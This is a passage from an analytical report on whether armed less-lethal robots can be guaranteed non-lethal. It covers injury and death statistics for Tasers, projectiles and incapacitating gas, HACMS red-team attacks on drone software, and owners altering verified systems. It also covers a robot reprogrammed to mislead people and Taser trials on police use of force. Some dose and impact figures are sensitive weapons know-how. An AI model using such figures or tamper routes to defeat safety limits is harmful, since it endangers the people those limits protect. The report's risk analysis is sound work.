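This is where the earlier figure of 30,000 uses for a bound of 1 in 10,000 comes from. A single death in those uses would raise the bound to about 1 in 6,300, and testers would need about 47,000 uses in total, with no second death, to bring it back to 1 in 10,000.

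Tests of electric weapons on volunteers are much smaller than this. *Human Health Risks of Conducted Electrical Weapon Exposure* (Baliatsas, Gerbecks and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 33 experiments and found no consistent evidence of harm. The most worrying result came from an experimental device that took over one volunteer's heartbeat. The device was never approved for public use, and a modified version had no significant effects. But 19 of the experiments had fewer than 30 participants, and the samples total only about 1,100 people, some of whom received no shock.

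In *Electrical effect on probe wounds after long time exposure*, Kunz, Ho and colleagues (2025) shocked 14 volunteers for 20 to 30 seconds with a TASER 10, a model released in 2023. The usual shock lasts five seconds, but officers may need longer to reach someone whom a drone has shocked from a distance. The volunteers had only small puncture wounds, and Kunz and colleagues concluded that the longer shock poses no higher risk to skin and underlying tissue. The sample is too small to establish this, because if the longer shock seriously injured one person in ten, there would still be a 23 percent chance of seeing no serious injury among 14 volunteers.

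The table shows the upper bound on the risk of death that each record would support if every participant had received a shock or exposure and nobody had died.

| Record | Size | 95 percent upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| Long shocks (Kunz and colleagues) | 14 people | 19 percent |
| Volunteer experiments (Baliatsas and colleagues) | about 1,100 people | 1 in 370 |
| Active Denial System (LeVine and Rutigliano) | 12,000 exposures | 1 in 4,000 |
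| Needed for 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 uses | 1 in 10,000 |

The 3/*n* shortcut is too inaccurate for 14 people, so the table gives the exact figure. The bound for the Active Denial System is also too low if some volunteers took part more than once, because repeated exposures of one healthy person provide little information about the risk to anyone else.

*Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical researchers, recommends asking how thoroughly a study looked for harm before trusting a finding of no harm. Kunz and colleagues examined the skin around the darts, which they had placed by hand, so nobody could lose an eye. They did not set out to study the heart.

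### When the vulnerable are missing from the trial

Law enforcement officers, who tend to be fit, were among the volunteers in 27 of the 33 experiments that Baliatsas and colleagues reviewed. The people whom police shock are often less healthy, and a small vulnerable group can account for nearly all the deaths.

Suppose that 1 percent of people have a 1 in 100 chance of dying from a shock and that everyone else faces no risk. The average risk is 0.01 × 0.01, or 1 in 10,000. A trial that admits only healthy volunteers will record no deaths, however large it is. Even a random sample of 1,100 people would include only about 11 from the vulnerable group and would have about a 90 percent chance of recording no deaths.

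*Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, a guide to drug safety, points out that the 3/*n* rule also works for subgroups. If 30,000 randomly chosen people received a shock and none died, the bound for people in general would be 1 in 10,000. But only about 300 of them would belong to the vulnerable group, so the bound for that group would be 1 in 100.

The average risk also changes with the population. If one in five people the robot shocks is vulnerable, the average rises to 0.2 × 0.01, or 1 in 500. At the 200,000 uses a year imagined earlier, that means 400 deaths instead of 20 with the same weapon and software.

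Researchers can't ethically test electroshock weapons on people with heart disease who have taken cocaine, so they have to rely on cases from the field, where the cause of a death is much harder to establish.

### Deaths after police force

Nielsen and colleagues describe William Bozeman and his team's study of 1,201 people whom US police shocked with electrical weapons between 2005 and 2008. Serious injuries were rare, but two people collapsed and died after intense struggles, one 5 minutes after the shock and the other 20 minutes after. One had an enlarged, weakened heart and had taken cocaine, and the other had antipsychotic drugs in their blood. The medical examiner decided that the weapon had not contributed to either death.

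If the shocks caused neither death, the upper bound on the death rate is 3/1,201, or about 1 in 400. If they caused both, the observed rate is 1 in 600 and the upper bound rises to about 1 in 190. Determining which is correct would require data the study doesn't have, on similar people who struggled just as hard and had the same drugs and heart conditions but were not shocked.

Other evidence suggests that the true rate isn't zero. Baliatsas and colleagues cite a Reuters database containing 163 deaths in which an electric weapon was listed in the autopsy as a cause or contributing factor. In *Distanzelektroimpulsgeräte (DEIG)*, a German review of the medical risks, Ackmann and Steven (2024) conclude that the weapons are fairly safe overall but can in rare cases be life-threatening. Neither source gives a rate, which would require the number of people shocked as well as the number of deaths.

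*Key Findings From AP's Investigation Into Police Force* (Dunklin, 2024) reports a much broader count by the Associated Press, university journalists and the television programme Frontline. They identified 1,036 people who died in the United States from 2012 to 2021 after police used force that is not supposed to kill. Medical officials cited the police as causing or contributing to about half of the deaths.

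Neither figure is the number of people these weapons killed. Stevens, Pritchard and Wieffering (2024), in *This Is How Reporters Documented 1,000 Deaths After Police Force*, explain that the list covers any force beyond handcuffs except firearms. The most common kinds were holding people face down and shocking them with Tasers. Some people on the list died of a drug overdose after very little force. But officials sometimes blamed drugs or illness and left out significant force, so their figure of half may be too low.

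The total is certainly too low. About 270 of the deaths were missing from all three of the best-known public databases. National mortality data recorded police involvement in at most 34 percent of all the deaths, so a fatality rate calculated from that data would be too low by a factor of about three.

Part of this record does not apply to robots, since a robot with a spray nozzle can't kneel on a person's back. But officers may later pin down the person it sprayed. A robot acting alone may also be unable to roll an unconscious person onto their side to help them breathe. The count is most useful for identifying who is at risk. Dunklin notes that people in a medical, mental health or drug emergency are especially vulnerable, even to light force. The volunteer experiments mostly leave these people out.

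### Rubber and plastic bullets

*Death, injury and disability from kinetic impact projectiles in crowd-control settings* (Haar, Iacopino and colleagues, 2017) is the main source of evidence on blunt projectiles. It combined 26 studies, published from 1990 to 2017, of people hit by rubber bullets, plastic bullets, bean bag rounds and similar ammunition. Of the 1,984 people injured, 53 died and 300 suffered permanent disability.

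The 3 percent death rate applies to the people in these studies, not to everyone hit by these projectiles. The studies mostly drew on hospital and similar records, so they largely leave out people who went home with a bruise and omit all shots that missed. Some studies also selected the worst cases. In the summary table by Haar and colleagues, 17 of the 53 deaths come from one forensic study in which everyone had died. Without it, the death rate falls to 1.8 percent. A single study of eye injuries accounts for 154 of the 300 disabled people. Death rates in individual studies range from zero to 100 percent, which reflects how researchers found their cases at least as much as how dangerous the weapons are.

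The review is much better evidence about which injuries lead to death or permanent disability. Of 310 eye injuries, 261 caused permanent blindness, while only 7 of 738 limb injuries caused permanent disability. About half of the deaths followed head or neck injuries. Bullets containing metal appeared more dangerous than those made only of rubber or plastic.

A designer might therefore want to prove that a robot fires only at the legs, but these projectiles can kill at close range and are inaccurate at long range. Many leave the barrel as fast as live ammunition, and the broad shape that makes them less likely to pierce the skin also makes their flight unpredictable. The launcher in the previous section, which needed a minimum distance of 5 metres, would also need a maximum distance. For some ammunition, there may be no distance at which a shot is both weak enough and accurate enough. Haar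 and colleagues found that recommended safe distances vary widely and are not well validated.

Newer projectiles with tips that collapse on impact may prevent some of the worst injuries, although they can also fly unpredictably. Some older designs remain in use. *Risks and regulation of rubber scattershot in Switzerland*, a 2024 review, describes eye injuries that have continued for many years from rounds that release many rubber pieces at once. Proving where the launcher points cannot guarantee that these pieces will miss the eyes of everyone in their path.

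### Whether these weapons prevent injuries

These figures measure the harm that less-lethal weapons do, but a police department also needs to know what would have happened without them. Nielsen and colleagues compared several types of force used by police, using 19 studies that covered 117,789 incidents. The table shows the average percentage of incidents in which the person police used force on was injured, with larger studies given more weight.

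| Type of force | All studies | Better studies only |
|---|---|---|
| Pepper spray | 20 | 6 |
| Electric weapon | 25 | 27 |
| Baton | 30 | 41 |
| Police dog | 43 | 96 |
| Physical force | 59 | 31 |

Pepper spray has the best figures in both columns, but the other figures are less reliable. The 96 percent for dogs comes from a single study. Some studies counted the small wounds from darts as injuries and others did not, which greatly affects the reported injury rates because nearly every successful hit leaves one.

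The strongest evidence in favour of electric weapons comes from police forces that adopted them. Three out of four studies found that injuries then fell, or were lower than in forces without the weapons, by 30 to 78 percent. One of the three covered 24,380 incidents and found reductions of 30 to 53 percent. These comparisons are more convincing than the averages in the table because they include the fights that the weapons replaced. They are still not experiments, and a force that buys new weapons may change its training at the same time. (A later section covers a randomised trial of Tasers.)

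The fourth study counted sudden deaths in custody instead of injuries. In the first year after police forces introduced the weapons, the death rate was 6.4 times as high as before. Injuries could still have fallen, because deaths are too rare to affect the injury rate much. A weapon that prevented many broken fingers but caused a few cardiac arrests could lower that rate. The Pentagon's "risk of significant injury" measure could hide a rise in deaths in the same way.

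A weapon can also look safer when police use it more widely. If they start to use it on calm people who are slow to obey, the injury rate per use will probably fall, because those people are less likely to struggle. Nielsen and colleagues suggest that this may explain why some forces with more permissive rules report less harm. The total number of injuries could still rise if police had previously dealt with such people by talking to them.

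The case for less-lethal weapons is strongest when the alternative is a gun. LeVine and Rutigliano describe a checkpoint near Najaf, Iraq, where American troops killed seven women and children in March 2003 when they fired on a van whose driver had ignored their warnings. A weapon that killed one person in 400 would have been far better. But a robot that used the same weapon where an officer would have waited would add deaths.

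### The dose problem

In October 2002, militants held about 750 people hostage in a Moscow theatre. Russian security forces released an incapacitating gas, reportedly a relative of the opioid fentanyl, then stormed the building and shot the unconscious captors. *Beware the Siren's Song* (Klotz, Furmanski and Wheelis, 2003) reports that 127 hostages died, about 17 percent of those held.

Klotz and colleagues argue that deaths on this scale were predictable. Their model treats incapacitation and death as separate effects of the same drug, each with its own dose curve:

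fraction affected = 1 / (1 + *D*/*A*)

Here *A* is the dose that people receive, and *D* is the dose that affects half of them. Suppose a drug incapacitates half of the people at 1 unit and kills half at 1,000 units. Its safety margin is 1,000, compared with typically 5 to 10 for ordinary anaesthetics.

1. A rescuer wants to incapacitate 99 percent of the people in the building, since even one conscious gunman could kill hostages. Solving the formula for *A* gives a dose of 99 units.
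2. At 99 units, the fraction killed is 1 / (1 + 1,000/99), or 9 percent.

Klotz and colleagues also cite a US military goal of incapacitating 98 percent of people while killing fewer than 0.5 percent. In their model, meeting that goal requires a safety margin of nearly 10,000.

In real conditions the dose can be higher, because people who have passed out keep breathing the gas until someone carries them out. Klotz and colleagues estimate that this can multiply the planned dose by ten or more. At 990 units, the formula predicts that half of them will die. A verified valve could release exactly the planned amount of gas and still not prevent this, because a person's dose depends on how long they stay in the room.

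The model's results depend heavily on the shape of the curves, which is a serious limitation. It assumes that the share of people affected matches the share of a body's receptors that the drug occupies, and nobody has shown that this holds for deaths. Squaring *D*/*A* in both formulas makes the curves steeper, so that a dose of about 10 units incapacitates 99 percent of people and kills only 1 in 10,000, which is about 900 times fewer deaths with the same safety margin. Klotz and colleagues accept that threshold effects could steepen the curves, but expect differences between people to flatten them more. They may well be right about a theatre full of people of all ages, but a proof that used their formula would still depend on a curve that researchers cannot measure near its lethal end.

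Irritants are a better choice for a robot than sedatives. CS, the most common tear gas, has a safety margin above 10,000, according to Klotz and colleagues, because it irritates the eyes and airways rather than sedating the brain. In *Toxic Chemicals as Weapons for Law Enforcement*, the International Committee of the Red Cross sees no technical line between incapacitating and lethal sedatives.

### The drone as a projectile

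A drone can injure someone by hitting them, even if it never uses its weapon. A drone that weighs 1 kilogram with its payload and flies at 50 mph (22.4 metres per second) has a kinetic energy of 0.5 × 1 × 22.4², or about 250 joules, whether the payload is pepper spray or a camera.

The US Federal Aviation Administration limits the injury that small drones flying over people may cause. In one category, a collision must not injure a person more severely than a rigid object would if it transferred 11 foot-pounds of energy (about 15 joules). The limit is 25 foot-pounds (about 34 joules) for drones in another category, which face tighter restrictions on where they may fly. The example drone carries about 17 times as much energy as the lower limit and 7 times as much as the higher one.

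The drone could still pass the test, because the limits concern the injury from the energy that reaches the person, and a drone that bends, breaks or glances off transfers only part of its energy. But without crash tests, a cautious engineer has to assume that it transfers all of it, and would have to keep the drone below about 5.5 metres per second (12 mph) near people to meet the lower limit.

A controller can enforce that speed, and the methods described earlier could prove that it does. The proof would not cover a fall after the motors stop, which is also a danger with geofenced drones. A 1-kilogram drone reaches the lower limit after falling 1.5 metres.

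### What a proof can inherit from the data

Engineers can combine a proof about a machine's output with medical data by adding two probabilities:

risk of death per use ≤ chance that the output exceeds its limit + risk of death when the output is within its limit

Suppose the chance of excessive output is 1 in 200,000, the demanding target from the previous section, and the medical bound is the 1 in 400 from Bozeman's study. The sum is 0.000005 + 0.0025, which is still about 1 in 400, so even perfect software would barely lower it. Improving this guarantee would require more medical data or a safer effector.

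The guarantee also has to specify the people it covers. If we accept the medical examiner's verdict on the two deaths, Bozeman's data would support a statement like: *among people similar to those whom US police shocked between 2005 and 2008, with the same weapons used in the same way, we are 95 percent confident that a shock kills no more than 1 in 400.* That figure applies only under those conditions. The officers in the study used older Tasers, while the TASER 10 fires its darts separately and at a higher speed. Its maker has since raised that speed from about 53 to 62.5 metres per second to get through clothing. If the dart's weight stayed the same, its energy rose by more than a third. The figure also would not carry over if a police force moved its robot from street arrests to a psychiatric ward.

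## Security tests and later changes to a verified system

Even if doctors knew exactly how much irritant people can tolerate, the robot would still have to respect that limit after a hacker attacked it and after its owner upgraded it. Proofs have held up very well against hackers, but they do little to stop an owner who wants to remove the limit, because the owner can usually replace the software, settings or weapon that the proof describes.

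### A helicopter under attack

In 2013 a team of professional hackers took control of the Unmanned Little Bird, a Boeing helicopter almost ten metres long that can fly with or without a pilot. DARPA had hired them for its High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems programme (HACMS), which aimed to build vehicle software without the bugs that hackers exploit. The break-in took less than an hour, according to Cofer, Gacek and colleagues in *A Formal Approach to Constructing Secure Air Vehicle Software*. *Formally Verified Software in the Real World* reports that the hackers could have crashed the helicopter or sent it wherever they liked. They also took over a hobby quadcopter in flight. They made it ignore its operator, crashed the operator's computer and then flew the quadcopter themselves, according to Fisher, Launchbury and Richards (2017) in *The HACMS program*.

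Researchers rebuilt the software of both aircraft around seL4, a microkernel with a machine-checked proof. A microkernel is the small core of an operating system, which controls what memory and devices each program may use. The theorems about seL4 include these:

- The kernel's code does exactly what its specification says.
- A program can never change another program's data unless the access policy allows it.
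- A program can never acquire more rights than the policy gives it.

The seL4 kernel has about 10,000 lines of code. Its correctness proof has about 480,000 lines and took 11 person-years. Because of the kernel's proven properties, the engineers could leave the camera software unchanged, bugs included, and isolate it in its own compartment. They rewrote much of the command-handling software in a language that rules out common memory errors. This gives weaker assurance than seL4's proof, since a program without memory errors can still do the wrong thing.

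The hackers, known as the red team, then tried again with the design documents, the source code and six weeks for each attempt. After the first round of changes, they could not break into the quadcopter by radio. In the next round, the researchers gave the red team full administrator rights over the camera's compartment, as if the team had already broken in. The red team destroyed the camera software but could not get out of the compartment or disturb the flight.

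In February 2017 the helicopter flew near Mesa, Arizona, with people on board, during two cyberattacks. One came from an infected device in a USB socket, and the other from camera software that tried to send the helicopter into forbidden airspace. Neither affected the flight, and a verified geofence kept the helicopter in its zone. DARPA's *HACMS*, a case study of the programme, reports that the test pilots noticed no difference in handling. Nobody had hacked the new system when DARPA (2025) reviewed the programme.

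Six weeks without a break-in would be modest evidence on its own, because a cleverer team might have succeeded. These results are more convincing because they match the theorems. The hackers destroyed the parts of the system that the proofs did not protect, but failed to reach the protected parts.

The same design would suit the irritant monitor described earlier. If the camera software and the monitor ran in separate compartments, a hacker who controlled the camera could not change the record of how much irritant each person had received. Collins Aerospace (2025) has begun to integrate seL4 into its drone mission software, which has connections for effectors as well as sensors.

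### What the proofs left out

HACMS assumed that the hardware worked correctly and that attackers had no physical access to the aircraft. The proofs do not rule out radio jamming. The helicopter's flight computer kept an ordinary commercial operating system and relied on the mission computer to shield it from the outside world. The argument connecting seL4's theorems to the security of the whole helicopter was partly informal.

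The kernel's proof has its own assumptions. seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* lists about 340 lines of low-level code and 1,200 lines of start-up code that the proof assumes are correct. The proof also assumes that nobody has tampered with the hardware, and it would not apply if a cosmic ray changed a value in memory.

The remaining bugs tend to be in such gaps, so an attacker would do well to start with the list of assumptions. Fisher and colleagues cite a project that tested compilers, which translate source code into machine code, by generating random programs. The project found 325 bugs across several compilers. One of the compilers, CompCert, had a proof of correctness, and its bugs were all in an unverified part or in the proof's model of the hardware. The verified part had none of the errors that the project found in the same part of every other compiler.

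Sensors are a bigger gap for an armed robot. A hacker who controlled the helicopter's camera could still send false data to the rest of the system, although other software checked it before use. False data would be enough to defeat the irritant monitor's limit. Isolation would stop the hacker from altering anyone's record, but the hacker could deliberately cause the tracking error described earlier by reporting the same man as someone new after each full dose. The version with a single cap for the whole incident would survive this attack because it doesn't use the camera to count.

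The proofs also put no limit on the mission. Cofer and colleagues assumed that an authorised user may give any command, including one that destroys the aircraft. They thought it would be a mistake to restrict in advance what a legitimate user can do with a military drone. They saw no straightforward defence if someone steals that user's identity.

For the quadcopter, researchers proved that every properly authenticated command that arrives will eventually reach the motors. This is a sensible property for a drone, which should obey its operator. In an armed robot with the same property, however, an authenticated command to raise the dose limit would be certain to take effect. A guarantee of non-lethality would therefore have to restrict the owner's control, which the HACMS proofs secured.

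### A considerate robot, reversed

An owner may need to change very little. *The Dark Side of Ethical Robots* (Vanderelst and Winfield, 2016) describes a robot that helped a person, played by a second robot, choose between two buttons, only one of which earned a reward. The helper had information about which button was correct. It predicted where the person was heading and the outcome of each of its own options, then chose the option that was best for the person. When the person headed for the wrong button, the helper waved its arms to point out the right one.

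The researchers then changed one line of code, which scored the predicted outcomes. One change made the robot competitive, and it took the reward itself. Another made it aggressive, and it directed the person to the wrong button even though it gained nothing.

The reported results cover only three repetitions of each case in a very simple game, but the conclusion hardly depends on the number of trials, because a program that can rank its options from best to worst for a person can use the same ranking to pick the worst. Dennis and colleagues had model-checked a similar prediction engine a year earlier, but that kind of proof depends on someone else having chosen the right priorities.

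The best protections in less-lethal weapons need information about how people get hurt, and that information can also be used to hurt them. A robot that holds fire near stairs has to detect stairs, so someone could reprogram it to fire only there. Better detectors would make the original robot safer and the altered one more dangerous. A cap on the total dose, set by a small tank, can't be misused this way because it uses no information about people. But the cap would not have saved the man on the staircase, so designers still need the detectors.

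### Conversion by setting, software or payload

Arms-control researchers have worried about easy conversion for years, mainly in connection with lethal weapons. In *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention*, Gubrud and Altmann (2013) argue that making a semi-autonomous weapon fully autonomous could be as simple as throwing a software switch. A remotely controlled vehicle with good sensors and a general-purpose computer might need only new software. They consider it virtually impossible to verify that no such option exists.

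*Toward a Ban on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* treats lethal autonomy as a set of features that engineers can add to most weapons. The essay argues that a few lines of code may separate a lethal robot from a non-lethal one, and that an owner could remove those lines before an inspection and restore them afterwards.

That claim goes too far for a robot whose only weapon is a spray. New software can make it spray more often, for longer or at more vulnerable people, but only a new payload can make it fire bullets. Police have already improvised some payloads (a later section covers the cases). Gubrud and Altmann also expect militarily powerful autonomous weapons to need large test programmes that would be hard to hide. This is less reassuring for a police robot, which needs to work only at short range and can use much of the same software as civilian machines.

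How much of the guarantee a change undoes depends on which part it affects. In *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*, Russell, Dewey and Tegmark (2015) give the general form of a conditional guarantee: if the surroundings satisfy the assumptions φ, the system's behaviour satisfies the requirements ψ. The theorem is about one particular design, so the design, φ and ψ can each change. The table applies this to the irritant robot with its 4-gram cap.

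| Change | What no longer holds | What engineers must repeat |
|---|---|---|
| Cap raised from 4 to 40 grams | ψ is now ten times weaker | The medical case for the new dose |
| New code in the monitor | The proof describes a different program | The proof |
| New camera software | The known rate of tracking errors, part of φ | Tests of perception |
| Stronger irritant, same tank | The link between grams and injury | The injury studies |
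| Projectile launcher instead of a nozzle | All of the above | Everything |

The first row is the easiest to overlook. A proof that works for any value of the cap, like the symbolic proofs for wheeled robots, remains valid at 40 grams, so the software passes every check even though the robot can spray a person with ten times as much as before. A better theorem would cover only a fixed range of settings, and the software would reject any setting outside it.

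Repeating the proof used to be the most laborious part of changing a verified system. *The seL4 verification project*, by Trustworthy Systems, describes the new verification work that seL4's developers have had to do for a new scheduler and for multicore processors. They also warn that some of seL4's properties are available only on certain platforms and configurations. AI is now good at finding proofs, so this work should shrink. Testing a new irritant won't get easier in the same way, because the evidence has to come from its effects on people's bodies. An owner could therefore have a new proof within a week without knowing how many people the new payload would kill.

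### Signatures, proofs and small tanks

One remedy is to let the robot run only approved software. The maker computes a hash of the program, a short code that changes if even one bit of the program changes, and signs it with a secret key. The robot will not start a program without a valid signature. Remote attestation also lets a distant server check which program has loaded. The server sends a fresh random number to a protected chip in the robot. The chip hashes the loaded program, signs the hash and the number together, and sends back the signed report. The random number stops anyone from passing off an old report as a new one.

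Vanderelst and Winfield consider a robot that must confirm its ethical rules with a secure server and stops working if the check fails. They think this is feasible but doubt that it would deter a determined designer or hacker. A designer can build the robot without the check. Signatures and attestation establish only that the program is the approved one, not that it is safe, and they don't verify what is in the tank.

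Proof-carrying code removes the need to trust whoever wrote a program. Necula and Lee's *Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking* describes a scheme in which the receiving computer publishes a safety policy and every program arrives with a proof that it obeys the policy. A simple checker validates the proof before the program runs. For the irritant robot, the policy could be that no release takes a record above 4 grams. Anyone could then write an update, and the robot would reject one that broke this rule, even if it came with a stolen signature. This is close to the hardware-enforced proofs in the "provably safe" proposals. But the policy and the checker are both on the receiving computer, so anyone who controls it can raise the limit to 40 grams or remove the checker.

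Hardware limits don't depend on software. If the tank holds 4 grams of irritant, no hacker can make the robot release 5. A narrow nozzle limits how fast the irritant comes out, and a spring can close the valve whenever the power fails. Someone with tools can fit a bigger tank or fill the old one with something stronger, but they have to do this on each robot separately. HACMS concentrated on remote attacks because one attack can hit many systems at once. A single update could raise the dose limit on 1,000 robots overnight. If a new tank took an hour to fit, changing all of them would take one mechanic about six months, and anyone who looked could see the new tanks.

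The limit holds for an incident only if nobody refills the tank during it, and a robot that can deal with only one or two people will need refilling often.

### The nuclear precedent

Engineers have gone to great lengths to keep one kind of weapon in its safe state. The Department of Defense's *Nuclear Surety*, a handbook chapter on nuclear weapons, sets numerical limits on the chance of a nuclear explosion before the weapon receives its enabling signals:

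- In normal storage and handling, the chance must not exceed one in a billion over the weapon's lifetime.
- In an accident, such as a plane crash or a fire, it must not exceed one in a million.

The requirements date from 1968. Weaver's *One in a Million, Given the Accident* describes one of the accidents that preceded them. In 1961 a bomber broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina, and the break-up and fall damaged or activated three of the four safety mechanisms on one of its bombs. A single low-voltage switch prevented a nuclear explosion. Other weapons had flown with that kind of switch in the wrong position because of short circuits or human error.

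Counting accidents could never have shown that a weapon met these limits. Wolfgang (2012), in *The Enhanced Nuclear Detonation Safety Theme*, gives the number of US nuclear weapon accidents as 32, none with a nuclear explosion. By the rule used earlier for deaths in testing, that record puts the risk per accident below about 9 percent, even if we assume that every accident fully tested the weapon's safety features. Engineers at Sandia, the laboratory responsible for these features, instead studied how parts fail. They found that circuit boards in a fire could melt and make new connections, which nobody had allowed for. They then designed weapons on these principles:

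1. Isolation: a barrier keeps electrical energy away from the parts that cause detonation.
2. Incompatibility: the switch through the barrier opens only for a complex pattern of pulses that no lightning strike or short circuit would produce.
3. Inoperability: some part that the weapon needs in order to detonate fails early in a fire, before the barrier does.
4. Independence: several such safeguards work separately, so engineers can multiply their failure rates.

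Like the paired staircase sensors, two independent safeguards can together meet the one-in-a-million limit if each fails once in 1,000 times. By the 3/*n* rule, engineers would need about 3,000 tests without a failure for each safeguard. A single safeguard would need 3 million to meet the limit alone.

Much of this would transfer to a less-lethal robot. Its valve could require a coded signal that a faulty wire cannot imitate, and a part that melts could disable the valve in a fire. The second principle is harder to apply. A nuclear weapon may not store the code that signals the intent to use it, so a person must enter it. An autonomous robot must have the code on board because it decides to fire without a person. A person could instead enter the code at the start of each mission, which would prevent the robot from firing in storage or on the way to the mission, but not from firing at the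 wrong person once it arrived.

The nuclear limits also do not cover authorised use, when a less-lethal weapon poses its main danger. The handbook requires that a nuclear weapon always detonate on its target when the President orders it. A one-in-a-billion standard for accidental firing would not prevent deaths from shocks and projectiles that the robot fired as intended.

Better safety features met resistance even for nuclear weapons. The Army objected to an extra switch in missile warheads because it might stop them from working. In 1990, only half of the stockpile had the new safety design, more than two decades after engineers first recommended it. Police forces might be just as reluctant to pay for parts that only serve to stop a robot from firing.

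### Outsiders and owners

Most of these remedies work far better against strangers than against the people who own the robot.

| Remedy | Against an outsider | Against the owner |
|---|---|---|
| Verified isolation | Contains remote attacks and infected components | Owner can install a different system |
| Signed software | Works unless the outsider steals the key | Works only if someone else holds the key |
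| Remote attestation | Exposes altered software | Works only if someone else runs the server and can disable the weapon |
| Proof-carrying code | Rejects updates that break the policy | Works only if someone else sets the policy and protects the checker |
| Small tank, fail-safe valve | Stops every remote attack on the dose | Makes changes slower and easier to see |
| Coded firing switch | Prevents accidental and unauthorised firing | Owner has the code |

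"The owner" is rarely one person. A police headquarters that keeps the signing key can stop its own officers from changing the system, and a manufacturer or regulator that keeps it can stop the headquarters. A national army is harder to stop, because its government can order the manufacturer to hand over the key or can build its own robots.

Gubrud and Altmann propose a tamper-proof recorder for governments that have agreed to a treaty. They call it a "glass box" because its design would be public. Each use of force, lethal or not, would produce a record of what the operator saw and ordered. The state would keep the record, and the box would store only the record's hash and the time. If inspectors questioned an attack, the state would have to produce a record that matched the hash and contained an order timed before the shot.

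The proposed recorder would show whether a person gave the order to fire, so it would rule out autonomous firing altogether. A version for autonomous robots could record each dose and the hash of the software that released it. An owner could still raise the limit, but would have to explain the recorded doses to an inspector.

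## Experiments on whether less-lethal weapons lead to more force

A robot that nobody has hacked or altered can still do more harm over time if its owner uses it more often. Critics suspect that less-lethal weapons encourage more frequent use, because an officer who would never shoot someone for refusing to move might well shock them. Researchers have tested this idea on police officers equipped with Tasers. They have also simulated international crises to study how drones and language models affect escalation, but those results are much less directly relevant to armed robots.

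### The City of London trial

The most direct test is a randomised trial with the City of London Police, which covers London's financial district. Between June 2016 and June 2017, researchers randomly chose 400 front-line shifts to include an officer with a Taser and compared them with 400 shifts without one. Random assignment should have given both groups a similar mix of quiet and rowdy shifts.

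*The "Less-Than-Lethal Weapons Effect"* (Ariel, Lawes et al., 2019) reports that officers with a Taser used force 48 percent more often than officers on shifts without one. Officers on the Taser shifts who didn't carry one used force 19 percent more often, and the rate across the whole police force was 23 percent higher.

Almost none of the extra force came from the Tasers themselves. In 5,981 incidents, officers drew them nine times and fired them twice, according to the University of Cambridge, where the lead researcher worked. The rest was other kinds of force, which can range from handcuffing to CS spray.

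The researchers attribute the increase to the "weapons effect", in which the sight of a weapon makes people more aggressive. The psychologist Leonard Berkowitz first demonstrated it in a 1967 laboratory experiment. On this account, suspects who see the Taser become more hostile, and officers respond with more force. Officers suffered six assaults on Taser shifts and three on the others, which fits the theory, but nine assaults are too few to show much. If assaults were equally likely on either kind of shift, chance alone would produce a split at least this uneven about half the time. In the blog post *Less than lethal weapons effect*, the social psychologist Benjamin (2020) makes a rough calculation from the published figures and concludes that the effect on assaults was small.

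Alternatively, carrying a Taser may make officers bolder, so that they step in sooner or grab someone they would otherwise have talked to. The trial can't separate the two explanations. Its lead researcher, Barak Ariel, argues that the police probably didn't start the trouble, since neither complaints nor injuries to suspects increased. Complaints fell from nine to five, but that difference could also easily be chance. The researchers recommend keeping Tasers out of sight, which might help if seeing the weapon provokes suspects but wouldn't restrain an officer who feels bolder for carrying one.

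The Police Federation of England and Wales, in *Federation responds to Cambridge University and City of London Police Taser research*, objected that the City of London Police is small and unusual, and that officers go to more dangerous incidents because they have Tasers. The second objection is a good one because randomising shifts doesn't randomise who answers which call within a shift, so the 48 percent figure may partly reflect more dangerous calls. The 23 percent figure is more robust because it includes every officer on the shift, whoever took those calls.

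Whatever the cause, force increased when the weapon was present, even though officers hardly ever fired it. A verified five-second limit on each shock would have held on every shift, but it would not have prevented any of the increase.

### Chicago's patrol officers get Tasers

In March 2010 the Chicago Police Department began issuing about 400 Tasers to patrol officers. Until then, only sergeants and field training officers had carried them. *The Introduction of Tasers and Police Use of Force* (Ba and Grogger, 2018) calls both of these groups "sergeants" and uses them for comparison, since they had Tasers throughout. The table shows the average monthly number of use-of-force incidents per 100 officers.

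| | January 2005 to February 2010 | March 2010 to August 2012 | September 2012 to December 2015 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patrol officers | 2.59 | 3.12 | 2.63 |
| Sergeants | 1.62 | 1.87 | 2.03 |

A simple before-and-after comparison would show that patrol officers' use of force rose by 20 percent and then returned almost to its old level. But something else, such as a rise in violent crime, could have affected the whole department. Ba and Grogger therefore subtract the change among sergeants from the change among patrol officers, a method called difference-in-differences:

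- In the first two and a half years, patrol officers rose by 0.53 and sergeants by 0.25. The difference of 0.28 is an increase of just over 10 percent on the patrol officers' original rate, though it is only marginally significant.
- In the later period, patrol officers rose by 0.04 and sergeants by 0.41. The difference of −0.37 is a decrease of 14 percent.

Between the two periods, the department bought a new model of Taser and retrained its officers. By then, the manufacturer's courses also covered heart risks, vulnerable people and officers' legal liability. Ba and Grogger conclude that training appears to matter. That is plausible, but the table gives reason for caution about the 14 percent decrease. Patrol officers used force about as often as they had before they got Tasers, and the estimate shows a decrease only because sergeants, the comparison group, used force more often. After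 the retraining, sergeants used their own Tasers less and other intermediate force, such as pepper spray, more. If only sergeants made that shift, their behavior is a poor guide to what patrol officers would have done without Tasers.

Many police departments buy Tasers in the hope of shooting fewer people. Ba and Grogger found no significant fall in the use of firearms in either period, and repeated this conclusion in *The Introduction of Tasers and Police Use of Firearms* (2019). However, shootings are so rare that their data could easily miss a real fall. Their best estimate for the later period is a drop of about a third, with a margin of error from a drop of more than four-fifths to a rise of about a fifth. Officers can choose the milder weapon when they have one, at least in training. In an exercise that Ba and Grogger also describe, officers faced potentially lethal resistance, and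 17 of the 32 without Tasers used their guns, compared with 7 of the 32 with Tasers.

### Why the studies disagree

Most American research on Tasers measures injuries, and its results are more favourable. *Use of Tasers carries no more risk than other methods* (Jacques, 2011) summarises two studies from the US National Institute of Justice, which found fewer injuries to both officers and suspects with less-lethal weapons. The before-and-after studies described earlier mostly agree. In Chicago, injuries fell among police officers but did not change significantly among civilians.

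These findings are compatible with an increase in force because, as Ba and Grogger point out, most of the injury studies measure injuries per incident rather than total injuries. The Washington State Patrol, for example, recorded 269 uses of force in the year before it adopted Tasers and 469 in the year after. Other things may have caused that rise, but the injury rate per incident would have had to drop by more than about 43 percent for total injuries to fall.

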